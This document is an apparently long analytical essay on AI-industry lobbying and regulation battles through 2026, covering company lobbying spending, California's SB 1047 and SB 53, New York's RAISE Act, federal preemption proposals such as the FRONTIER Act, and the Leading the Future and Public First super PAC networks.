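Even these figures are imprecise. POGO put third-quarter lobbying spending by Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.5 million, but the companies' declarations add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting differences. Nvidia uses the tax-law definition of lobbying, which also covers work on state legislation and appeals to the public, while the other two use the narrower definition in the lobbying law.

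Nvidia's quarterly figures also conflict. Infobae reports that its spending rose 53.5 percent in the third quarter, which implies about $1.4 million in the second and $2.5 million in the first. But UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026) reports that the third quarter was Nvidia's first above $2 million, so its yearly total is best treated as approximate.

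Much of this money has little to do with existential risk. Anthropic's filing lists child safety, export controls, the order renaming AI and a bill on data centres' electricity costs. OpenAI's lists copyright as well as safety oversight, security tests for frontier models and an exemption from competition law for sharing information. Nvidia lobbied on mobile networks and quantum computing, and Meta's total includes lobbying for its social-media business, which Congress has criticised for years.

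Companies want government support as well as less regulation. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) quotes Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She considers the lobbying "as much about deterring regulation" as about winning an industrial policy that supports AI companies. The companies also had a new reason to care about rules on releasing models, since the government had halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model in June over cybersecurity concerns.

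Companies far outspend outside groups, and Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. But Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstates the imbalance when he says, in a quote published by Infobae, that "all the money" is on the side of no regulation. Anthropic, which publicly supports binding rules for frontier developers, spent 50 percent more than OpenAI in the first nine months of 2026. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private, so Anthropic's spending does not by itself prove that it lobbies for strict rules.

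### Trade associations

Companies also lobby through trade associations, which can take positions that would embarrass a single company. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that the associations generally oppose any regulation of general-purpose AI. Another interviewee thought an apparent industry consensus was by far the biggest channel of influence, because governments often defer to it. The associations' large members may have more say in forming that consensus.

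Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that the federal government would save roughly $600 billion by the end of 2035 if Congress overrode the states' AI laws. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue, which Wagener expects because companies would adopt AI faster, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

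About 94 percent of the "saving" that CCIA estimates from preemption depends on its own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity. If preemption raised tax revenue by half as much as Wagener expects, the total would fall to about $320 billion. If preemption did not speed up adoption at all, only $39 billion would remain. The estimate also leaves out the downsides of preemption, such as the cost of accidents that state laws might prevent. Lobbyists may still find it useful, because opponents of preemption rarely have a competing number.

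CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025. States enacted 131 of them, about one in nine. Companies have to comply only with the enacted bills, although the total sounds more alarming.

### Lobbying on the EU AI Act

Cédric O, a former senior government official who had been known as a critic of the technology industry, was a co-founder of the French AI developer Mistral. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently said he then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements of the European Union's AI Act. Interviewees also described industry attempts to widen the Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing power threshold above which a model counts as advanced.

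The final Act covers general-purpose models but exempts open-source ones from some duties unless they pose a systemic risk, so Mistral got part of what it wanted. We can't tell how much of that was due to O, because the French government also wanted lighter rules for European companies, and many researchers with no stake in Mistral support open-source AI.

OpenAI tried to influence the same law. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) cites a white paper in which the company urged European regulators to interpret "high-risk" narrowly for general-purpose AI. Altman was publicly calling for regulation in 2023, so critics saw this as hypocrisy. A person can consistently want rules for extremely capable systems and object to treating every general-purpose model as high-risk. But a legislator who heard only the public statements would have been misled about what OpenAI wanted.

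One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that in 2023, senior members of the European Commission held 77 percent of their registered meetings on AI with industry.

### The White House Accord

A company can also offer a voluntary pledge. On 29 September 2026 Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the executives as Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google. The one-page document asks companies for four layers of protection:

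1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do, and that stop it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees repairs.

The accord sets no penalties or deadlines and is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose who examines it and how. Its terms are also weaker than what Amodei and Altman had promised earlier that month, which was to give evaluators roughly the same access as an employee.

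Zuckerberg seems to have written the first draft of the AI industry pledge. Gold (2026) reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* that the idea came from a conversation at the state dinner for Xi the week before. Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and they discussed concerns about AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Zuckerberg then spoke to Huang and sent a draft to other executives before their lunch with Trump.

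Stan (2026) sets out the evidence for this account in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The original report cited one person familiar with the matter, and two others confirmed it. Politico then spoke to five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the chief architect. Two of them said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. All these sources are anonymous and some may be the same people, but two newsrooms reached the same conclusion. Meta declined to comment to Politico. Microsoft and Amazon sent people to the lunch but did not sign.

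If the reports are right, a company that may have to obey future AI rules wrote the first draft of the government's main statement on AI safety. But that doesn't prove Zuckerberg changed anyone's mind. About ten days before the dinner, Speaker Johnson had told CNN that companies should be responsible for policing safety and that a moratorium would let China win, so Zuckerberg may have offered him a document that matched Johnson's existing views.

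It is still unclear whether the accord will be a substitute for law or a first step towards it. The text allows for its measures to become law later, and Zuckerberg called it a start. The signatories' response to a bill making the four layers compulsory would be a good test of their intentions.

### What disclosure records leave out

The conversation at the state dinner shows how much can happen outside the records. A US lobbying report gives the total spent, the subjects, the names of the registered lobbyists, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. It does not have to identify the legislators they met or what they asked for. A chief executive who lobbies only occasionally does not have to register. The reports also omit research grants, most conferences and the salaries of fellows, so they leave out much of what the people Wei and colleagues interviewed considered important, and much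 of what philanthropists do.

Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) warns that a company that lists a bill in these reports may support it, oppose it or want to change one clause, and that a large total does not show that the company got what it wanted. Companies often spend most when they expect to lose, so higher spending can be a sign of weakness.

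Legislators also tend to meet people they already agree with. If a senator meets Nvidia's lobbyists ten times and then votes as Nvidia hoped, the meetings may have persuaded him, or he may have welcomed them because he already sided with Nvidia. Meetings with allies can still matter, because they give a willing legislator arguments and draft text to use.

Access to officials can fail to change the outcome. In Connecticut, CCIA opposed SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a committee hearing in March 2026. In May it wrote to Governor Ned Lamont to ask for a veto, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed the bill.

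## How bills have been fought over

Bills leave a better public record than private meetings do, because anyone can compare each version of a bill with what campaigners claimed about it and see which clauses were cut along the way.

### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut it down. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. AGORA's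 *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, also lists annual audits and a duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The state's attorney general could have sued violators. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model that had just crossed the $100 million threshold, the maximum would have been $10 million and then $30 million.

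Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill, and the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of its official sponsors. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The opponents included Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Y Combinator, a company that funds and advises start-ups. People on both sides had conflicts of interest. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who wrote against the bill, ran a start-up in which Andreessen Horowitz had invested. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that sold AI-safety tools, and he gave up his stake after critics pointed it out.

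Andreessen Horowitz launched a website that gave Californians a form letter to send to their representatives and said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The journalist Garrison Lovely, a critic of this campaign, writes in *Lies and deception* that Congresswoman Nancy Pelosi cited Li and several other members of Congress when she came out against the bill, and that OpenAI then cited Pelosi and those members in its own letter. Governor Newsom therefore heard from several prominent opponents who were partly relying on one another.

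### The claims about jail, start-ups and open models

Y Combinator organised a letter saying that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The claim distorted a real provision of the bill. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* explains that an earlier version required developers to state, before training a model and under penalty of perjury, whether it could have hazardous capabilities. Chris Lengerich, a start-up founder, objected that nobody could know this in advance.

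Lengerich's objection was reasonable, but, as Wiener replied, a person commits perjury only by knowingly making a false statement under oath, so a developer who honestly failed to foresee misuse would not have committed a crime. *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha*, published by Andreessen's firm, a16z, was closer to the truth. It said that developers could go to jail for "misrepresenting" a model's capabilities, which is right if misrepresenting means lying. In August 2024 legislators removed the perjury clause and kept only civil penalties for false statements.

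The final text gave little support to the claim that the bill would crush start-ups, because very few start-ups spend $100 million on training a model. Wiener slightly overstated the opposite case when he said that the bill didn't apply to start-ups, since a few well-funded ones do train frontier models. Start-ups had more reason to complain about the California Legislature's April version, which had no cost threshold and also covered any model likely to perform as well as one that took 10^26 operations to train in 2024. Smaller and smaller companies could have built such models as training methods improved. Under the final text, a start-up that further trained another developer's covered model would have had a developer's duties only if it spent more than $10 million on that training.

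Andreessen Horowitz also said that the bill would "stifle open-source AI", according to Fortune (2024). One version of this argument was that a developer cannot shut down a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The final text dealt with that problem by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls. But the bill still required developers to take reasonable care that modified copies did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and people who download a model can often remove its safeguards cheaply. A company such as Meta would therefore have taken a legal risk whenever it published a model above the threshold.

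The bill could well have discouraged companies from releasing the largest open models, although it did not ban open models and nearly all of them were too small to be covered. Supporters can reply that discouraging these releases would have been a benefit, because a developer should hesitate before giving everyone a model that can be cheaply turned into an assistant for making biological weapons.

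Pirate Wires' *Groundswell of Opposition to AI Bill 1047* (2024) reports that Andreessen Horowitz sent Wiener a 14-page letter in August, arguing that his defence of the bill did not match its wording. The letter called the requirements "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for a competitive industry (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). Two weeks later, legislators amended the bill to remove the perjury clause, drop a planned regulatory agency, and require developers to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance" of safety.

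### The votes and the veto

The state Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May. After the August amendments, the Assembly passed it 48–16 and the Senate approved the new version 30–9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine although the bill had become weaker. The campaign against the bill may have persuaded the new opponents, or they may have paid little attention to it until it became controversial.

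Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Overriding the veto would have taken two-thirds of each chamber, or 27 of the 40 senators and 54 of the 80 Assembly members. The bill had enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly.

Newsom's main stated reason was that the bill regulated models by their size rather than by how people use them. Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047* summarises his concern that a small model in a high-risk setting would escape the rules while a large model in a harmless one would face them. This is a fair criticism of any size threshold, but it is weaker against a law about catastrophes, because the most capable models are the most likely to cause them. It also cannot have been his whole objection, because a year later he signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

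### SB 53 and OpenAI's subpoenas

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics, including Li, for advice on regulating frontier AI. They recommended public disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic danger. The law does not forbid the release of a dangerous model, and legislators removed a requirement for outside audits shortly before the final vote. Each company therefore largely sets its own standard. The state can fine a company for breaking its published commitments, but it has much less to enforce if those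 commitments are vague.

Anthropic endorsed the bill in September. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August, asking California to treat companies as compliant if they already met certain European or federal standards. That would have spared companies duplicate paperwork but left California dependent on rules it did not write.

In October 2025 Nathan Calvin wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, a small nonprofit that had sponsored SB 53. He said the subpoena arrived while legislators were still debating the bill, and that OpenAI asked for his private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees, as well as documents about SB 53. Several other nonprofits that had criticised the company said they had received subpoenas too.

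Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the subpoenas were part of the company's defense against Musk's lawsuit to stop its restructuring. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, and OpenAI wanted to know whether he was funding its critics. Kwon called such demands normal in a lawsuit and said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Encode denied that Musk funded it.

Kwon's explanation is a good reason to ask Encode about Musk, but a poor one to ask for documents about SB 53, which had nothing to do with the restructuring, or to demand papers from groups that had taken no part in the case. Lawyers routinely ask for more than they need, so the broad wording doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. Joshua Achiam, who worked on OpenAI's mission, said publicly, "this doesn't seem great." The subpoenas did not stop the bill, but they may discourage small groups from opposing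 a large company in future, because answering a subpoena costs money whatever the sender's motive.

### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, written by state senator Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to decide on it. A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon pass agreed changes, and Hochul used this power in December to bring the act close to California's law.

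| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million to train one model | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $100 million spent on training | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
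| Highest fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Outcome | Vetoed | Law | Changed after passage | Law, from January 2027 |

Hochul removed the release ban, the strongest part of the RAISE Act, and cut the fines by 90 percent. AI-safety advocates kept the 72-hour deadline and gained a new state office to oversee developers. Companies got rules much like those they already had to follow in California. Both sides got some of what they wanted, but the companies that opposed a release ban got more.

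### Illinois and Colorado

Illinois and Colorado moved in opposite directions in May 2026. Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes as a measure to increase transparency and accountability in the largest models. Trump had ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws five months earlier, but his order did not stop frontier AI bills from spreading.

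Colorado weakened its 2024 AI Act. The act dealt with discrimination by software that helps make decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, a harm far removed from extinction. Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on notifying people. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, as saying the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

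The lawsuits may have contributed to Colorado's retreat, but federal pressure was at most one of several reasons. Polis had expressed doubts when he signed the original act in 2024, and legislators had already postponed it once.

### The 99–1 vote

The national fight over state AI laws began in earnest in May 2025, when the House passed, by one vote, a huge tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on such laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in it.

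In the Senate, Ted Cruz led the effort to keep the moratorium. According to Fox News' *State-level AI rules survive — for now — as Senate sinks moratorium*, the Republicans Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Ron Johnson worked together to block it. Blackburn, from Tennessee, wanted to protect children, consumers and artists from AI. She negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it and proposed removing the moratorium. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

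That result shows that the moratorium lacked a majority that night and that few senators wanted to go on record in its favour. It doesn't show near-unanimous support for state AI laws, though it is often taken as evidence of that. Cruz himself was among the 99, and once the compromise had collapsed, supporters of a moratorium gained nothing by voting for a measure that was going to fail. Many senators still wanted a national standard of some kind.

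House Republicans considered adding a moratorium to the annual defence bill later that year but gave up. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, called the idea "controversial" and said the White House was looking for something that would work while preserving states' rights. Hawley accepted the argument for a single standard but suggested starting with a ban on chatbots for minors, which was not the kind of standard the industry wanted.

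### An executive order and a four-page framework

Trump acted without Congress in December 2025 by signing Executive Order 14365. It created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws could lose part of their federal broadband money. Sacks, the White House adviser, said the administration would not target laws protecting children online, according to Lau and colleagues. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states."

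DeSantis was right about the law, although federal agencies can sometimes use powers Congress has given them to override state laws. The task force began work in January 2026. Several months later, National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* found that the Commerce Department's review and related steps at two other agencies had stalled.

In July, one of those agencies, the Federal Trade Commission, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to preempt state law.

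Political pressure could work where the order had no legal force. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Doug Fiefia's frontier-model bill. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans, as California does, and child-protection plans for popular chatbots. The bill died in the Senate, but Fiefia plans to bring it back.

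In a four-page framework published in March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It opposed creating a new AI regulator and opposed state laws on how companies develop models. The framework had no legal effect, but it showed Republicans in Congress what Trump might sign. The trade association CCIA welcomed it, while EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

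### From a freeze to a floor

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first detailed bipartisan proposal on 4 June 2026. Their 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, offered AI-safety advocates much of what they had lost in California. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would have required safety plans and outside audits every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day. In return, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies build AI, for a period of three years.

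Opposition came quickly, much of it from Trahan's own side. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) records that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the freeze in court to get other state laws struck down. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling".

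Obernolte and Trahan then put the frontier-safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of duties:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on its capabilities and risks when releasing it, and must report critical safety incidents.
- A company with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must also publish and follow a safety plan, with an audit every year.
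- A company with revenue above $5 billion and $10 billion of such spending must also hire a licensed outside body to assess continuously whether it is controlling catastrophic risks well enough.

"Well enough" means that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This could be very hard to judge, because specialists' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

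The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An emergency order would lapse after 45 days, and a final order after 90 unless the secretary made a new finding. This goes further than SB 1047, which gave no official a comparable power to stop development. But the provision would also protect companies, because federal officials could restrict a frontier model on these grounds only through such an order, and developers could challenge the order in court.

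The July bill had a much narrower preemption clause than the June draft. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate the use of AI, protect minors and apply their general laws. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive.

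The revision only partly won over Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI regulation. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objects to the preemption clause and complains that whistleblowers have no way to report violations. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, was more positive. In a press release on Capitol Releases, she called the act "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" and praised its narrower preemption.

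On 19 November, two weeks after Democrats won the House, Trahan released an outline that adopted floor preemption. The table shows how much the proposals had changed in 18 months.

| Proposal | State laws it would override |
|---|---|
| Moratorium, mid-2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years |
| House draft, June 2026 | Laws on how companies develop AI, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
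| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one |

Objections from advocates and state lawmakers may have caused the last change. The election explains it at least as well, because Trahan no longer needed Republican votes to pass a bill in the next House.

### One national standard or many state laws

The best argument for one national standard is that a catastrophe would cross state borders. A model developed in California could help someone attack a power grid in Ohio, and Ohio's voters have no say over California's rules. Testing models properly also requires classified information about weapons and cyberattacks, which the federal government has and states lack. Fiefia, one of the best-known defenders of state laws, accepts part of this argument. At the December panel, Keith reports, he said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state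 lines and leave matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety to the states.

Matt Schruers of CCIA said that state laws can contradict one another. Some require companies to check users' ages, while others restrict collecting the information needed to do so. He said that some services might leave states where compliance becomes too difficult, and that the industry does not seek preemption "for its own sake."

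These conflicts are a problem for companies that offer services to the public, but they are a weaker argument for overriding frontier-safety laws, because the few states that have such laws have kept them similar. New York rewrote its act to resemble California's, and both apply mainly to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford to file two reports.

The best argument for state laws is that they already exist, while Congress has debated AI since 2023 without passing a comprehensive safety law. If Congress overrides state rules and puts little in their place, developers may face no binding rules at all. A weak federal law would also be hard to fix, because passing a new one takes so many votes. States can try different approaches and correct their mistakes sooner, and a state attorney general can act when a president's appointees prefer not to. In line with this last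 point, the FRONTIER Act lets state attorneys general enforce much of it.

Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, proposed at the same panel that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them. States would then have little reason to go further, and courts could resolve any direct conflicts. His proposal suggests that much of the dispute is about how strict the federal law should be. If Congress first passed a law stricter than California's, AI-safety advocates would have less reason to object to preemption and companies would have less reason to want it.

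Under floor preemption, it can be unclear whether a state law is stricter than the federal one. Suppose a federal law required annual audits and incident reports within 72 hours, and a state law required reports within 24 hours but no audits. If courts compare the laws clause by clause, the state's deadline survives, but if they compare them as a whole, the entire state law may be preempted. Companies would also still have to track 50 legislatures, which is what they wanted a national standard to prevent.

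### The federal bills in December 2026

At the start of December, there was no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in the full House in December, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. But Trahan was still rewriting the bill and had published only an outline of the new version. Her changes include audits and disclosure when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

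LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors from both parties on the bill as introduced, and the bill had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November. Any bill that has not passed will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so Trahan will have to introduce hers again.

Congress faces competing proposals for regulating AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists a ban on superintelligence proposed by Sanders and Greg Casar, Ted Lieu's kill-switch bill, and Congressman Ro Khanna's plans to prohibit models that can improve themselves until safeguards exist. The Sanders–Casar bill defines superintelligence partly by the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without permission, both of which current models have shown to some degree. Wiener, whom San Francisco has elected to Congress, wants federal safety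 rules with independent checks. In the Senate, Blackburn has proposed overriding state laws only where they conflict with her own bill, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees an opening for light-touch rules. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), he argues that any bill will have to survive a veto by an administration that wants little regulation. If every member votes, all 259 Democrats in the new House would still need 31 Republicans to override a Trump veto there. Democrats could instead pass nothing and leave the state laws in place, which gives those who want a national standard a reason to compromise.

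### What the cases share

In California and New York, legislators passed bans on releasing dangerous models, and governors then stopped them. Both states kept requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents, and similar requirements were later proposed in Congress. Companies that oppose a release ban can accept disclosure, since most frontier developers already publish some safety information. Disclosure rules also let a governor act on AI without being responsible for driving developers away.

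Outside audits, among the strongest provisions, were dropped from SB 53 but returned in the FRONTIER Act, along with a power to suspend dangerous models. This makes it hard to say who won the fight over even a single bill. SB 1047 failed, but it led to SB 53, which became the model for New York. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, the stronger bill, Congress might have overridden it sooner, or other states might have copied it.

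It is even harder to tell which tactic decided a case, because campaigners used so many at once. Before Newsom's veto, they used form letters, open letters, polls, private lobbying and statements by famous scientists. Newsom may also have been thinking of California's economy or his own political future. He might have vetoed the bill without any campaign, or because of a single unrecorded conversation. The same tactic also had different results: industry asked the governors of California and Connecticut for a veto and got only one.

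These cases are also a biased sample. They are famous because both sides fought over them, while bills that died quietly in committee left little evidence of who stopped them. The sample will understate companies' influence if they are most effective when they prevent a bill from getting a hearing, and overstate it if they often spend heavily on bills that would have failed anyway.

Researchers could better measure the effect of lobbying by listing every frontier-AI bill in all 50 states, including the forgotten ones, and recording who opposed each before anyone knew the outcome. They could then compare bills that had similar texts and went before similar legislatures but faced different amounts of opposition. This would still not fully separate the effect of lobbying from its causes, because companies choose to fight the bills they think are most likely to pass.

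## Who pays for the campaigns

Donors can try to change who sits in Congress instead of fighting bills one at a time. Two networks of political groups did this in 2026. Leading the Future wants light-touch rules, and Public First wants stricter ones. Their super PACs' public filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) record much of what they did. The networks also announce their own totals, which are usually larger than those in the filings.

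### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry funded for the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as raising a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and spending on allies and possible allies in both parties.

Fairshake's best-known target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio and a critic of crypto, who lost his seat. Fairshake also spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost California's Senate primary, according to *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The money may not have decided either race, since Trump carried Ohio easily that year and Porter was running against a stronger Democrat, Adam Schiff. But the strategy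 can work even if it didn't, because a legislator who believes that Fairshake ended Brown's career may avoid annoying the industry.

The crypto industry also gained allies in Congress. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* reports that the industry spent more than $130 million through super PACs in 2024, and names two Democratic senators it supported who later voted for a major cryptocurrency law.

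Leading the Future and Fairshake have people and donors in common. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, has also been a strategist and spokesman for Fairshake, and Andreessen Horowitz was one of Fairshake's largest donors. The other leader, Zac Moffatt, is a Republican consultant. Like Fairshake, Leading the Future helps candidates by advertising on the issues their voters care about. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that the group's advertisements would discuss subjects such as economic opportunity and immigration, and might not mention AI.

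The network opposed Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, as a warning to others. Bores writes in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* that he learned in November 2025 that he was its main target, and three weeks later that it would spend at least $10 million against him. It eventually spent $8.2 million against him and nothing against any other federal candidate. The rest of its spending on federal races supported candidates, with 50 percent of the total spent supporting Republicans and 28 percent supporting Democrats.

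Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, describes his network as an answer to this threat. He told NOTUS that candidates who raise AI policy should not have to fear that "the Death Star is gonna show up at your doorstep." Both networks therefore want to look well funded to candidates, which is a good reason to check their announcements against the filings.

### The two networks

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a profile that draws on FEC records, lists $75.1 million in donations to the network's lead committee. Almost all of it came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, added $100,000. The venture capitalist Ron Conway gave $500,000 directly to Think Big, the Democratic arm, and a technology company gave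 $250,000 to American Mission, the Republican one.

The network also names Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, as a backer, but he is not on this list of individual donors. He may have given through a company, or to the nonprofit Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors.

Public First has a nonprofit at its centre instead of a super PAC. Former congressmen Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group that passes money to three super PACs. Anthropic has given the nonprofit $40 million in two gifts of $20 million. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to one of the super PACs in May.

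The table sets out what is publicly known about both. A dash means that the FEC-based accounts give no comparable total.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Arm for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Arm for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
| Other super PACs | Leading the Future (lead committee), Building the Future | Public First PAC |
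| Nonprofit that need not name donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, $50 million together; the Brockmans, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million; Amodei, $1 million |
| Announced as a pledge or goal | $100 million at launch, later $140 million | $50 million |
| Raised, by its own count | $125 million in the second half of 2025 | Over $80 million by June 2026, before Anthropic's second gift |
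| Raised by its super PACs from outside donors, in FEC records | About $76 million | About $3.4 million from April to June 2026 (Public First PAC only) |
| Spent on the midterms, highest reported figure | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Spent for or against federal candidates, in FEC records | $37.3 million | – |

### Money pledged, raised and spent

When Leading the Future launched in August 2025, *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reported that it had "amassed $100 million". The filings record only $25 million by that date, which Andreessen and Horowitz had given four days earlier. The Brockmans' money arrived in September. So most of the $100 million had only been promised, which candidates who read the news in August could not have known.

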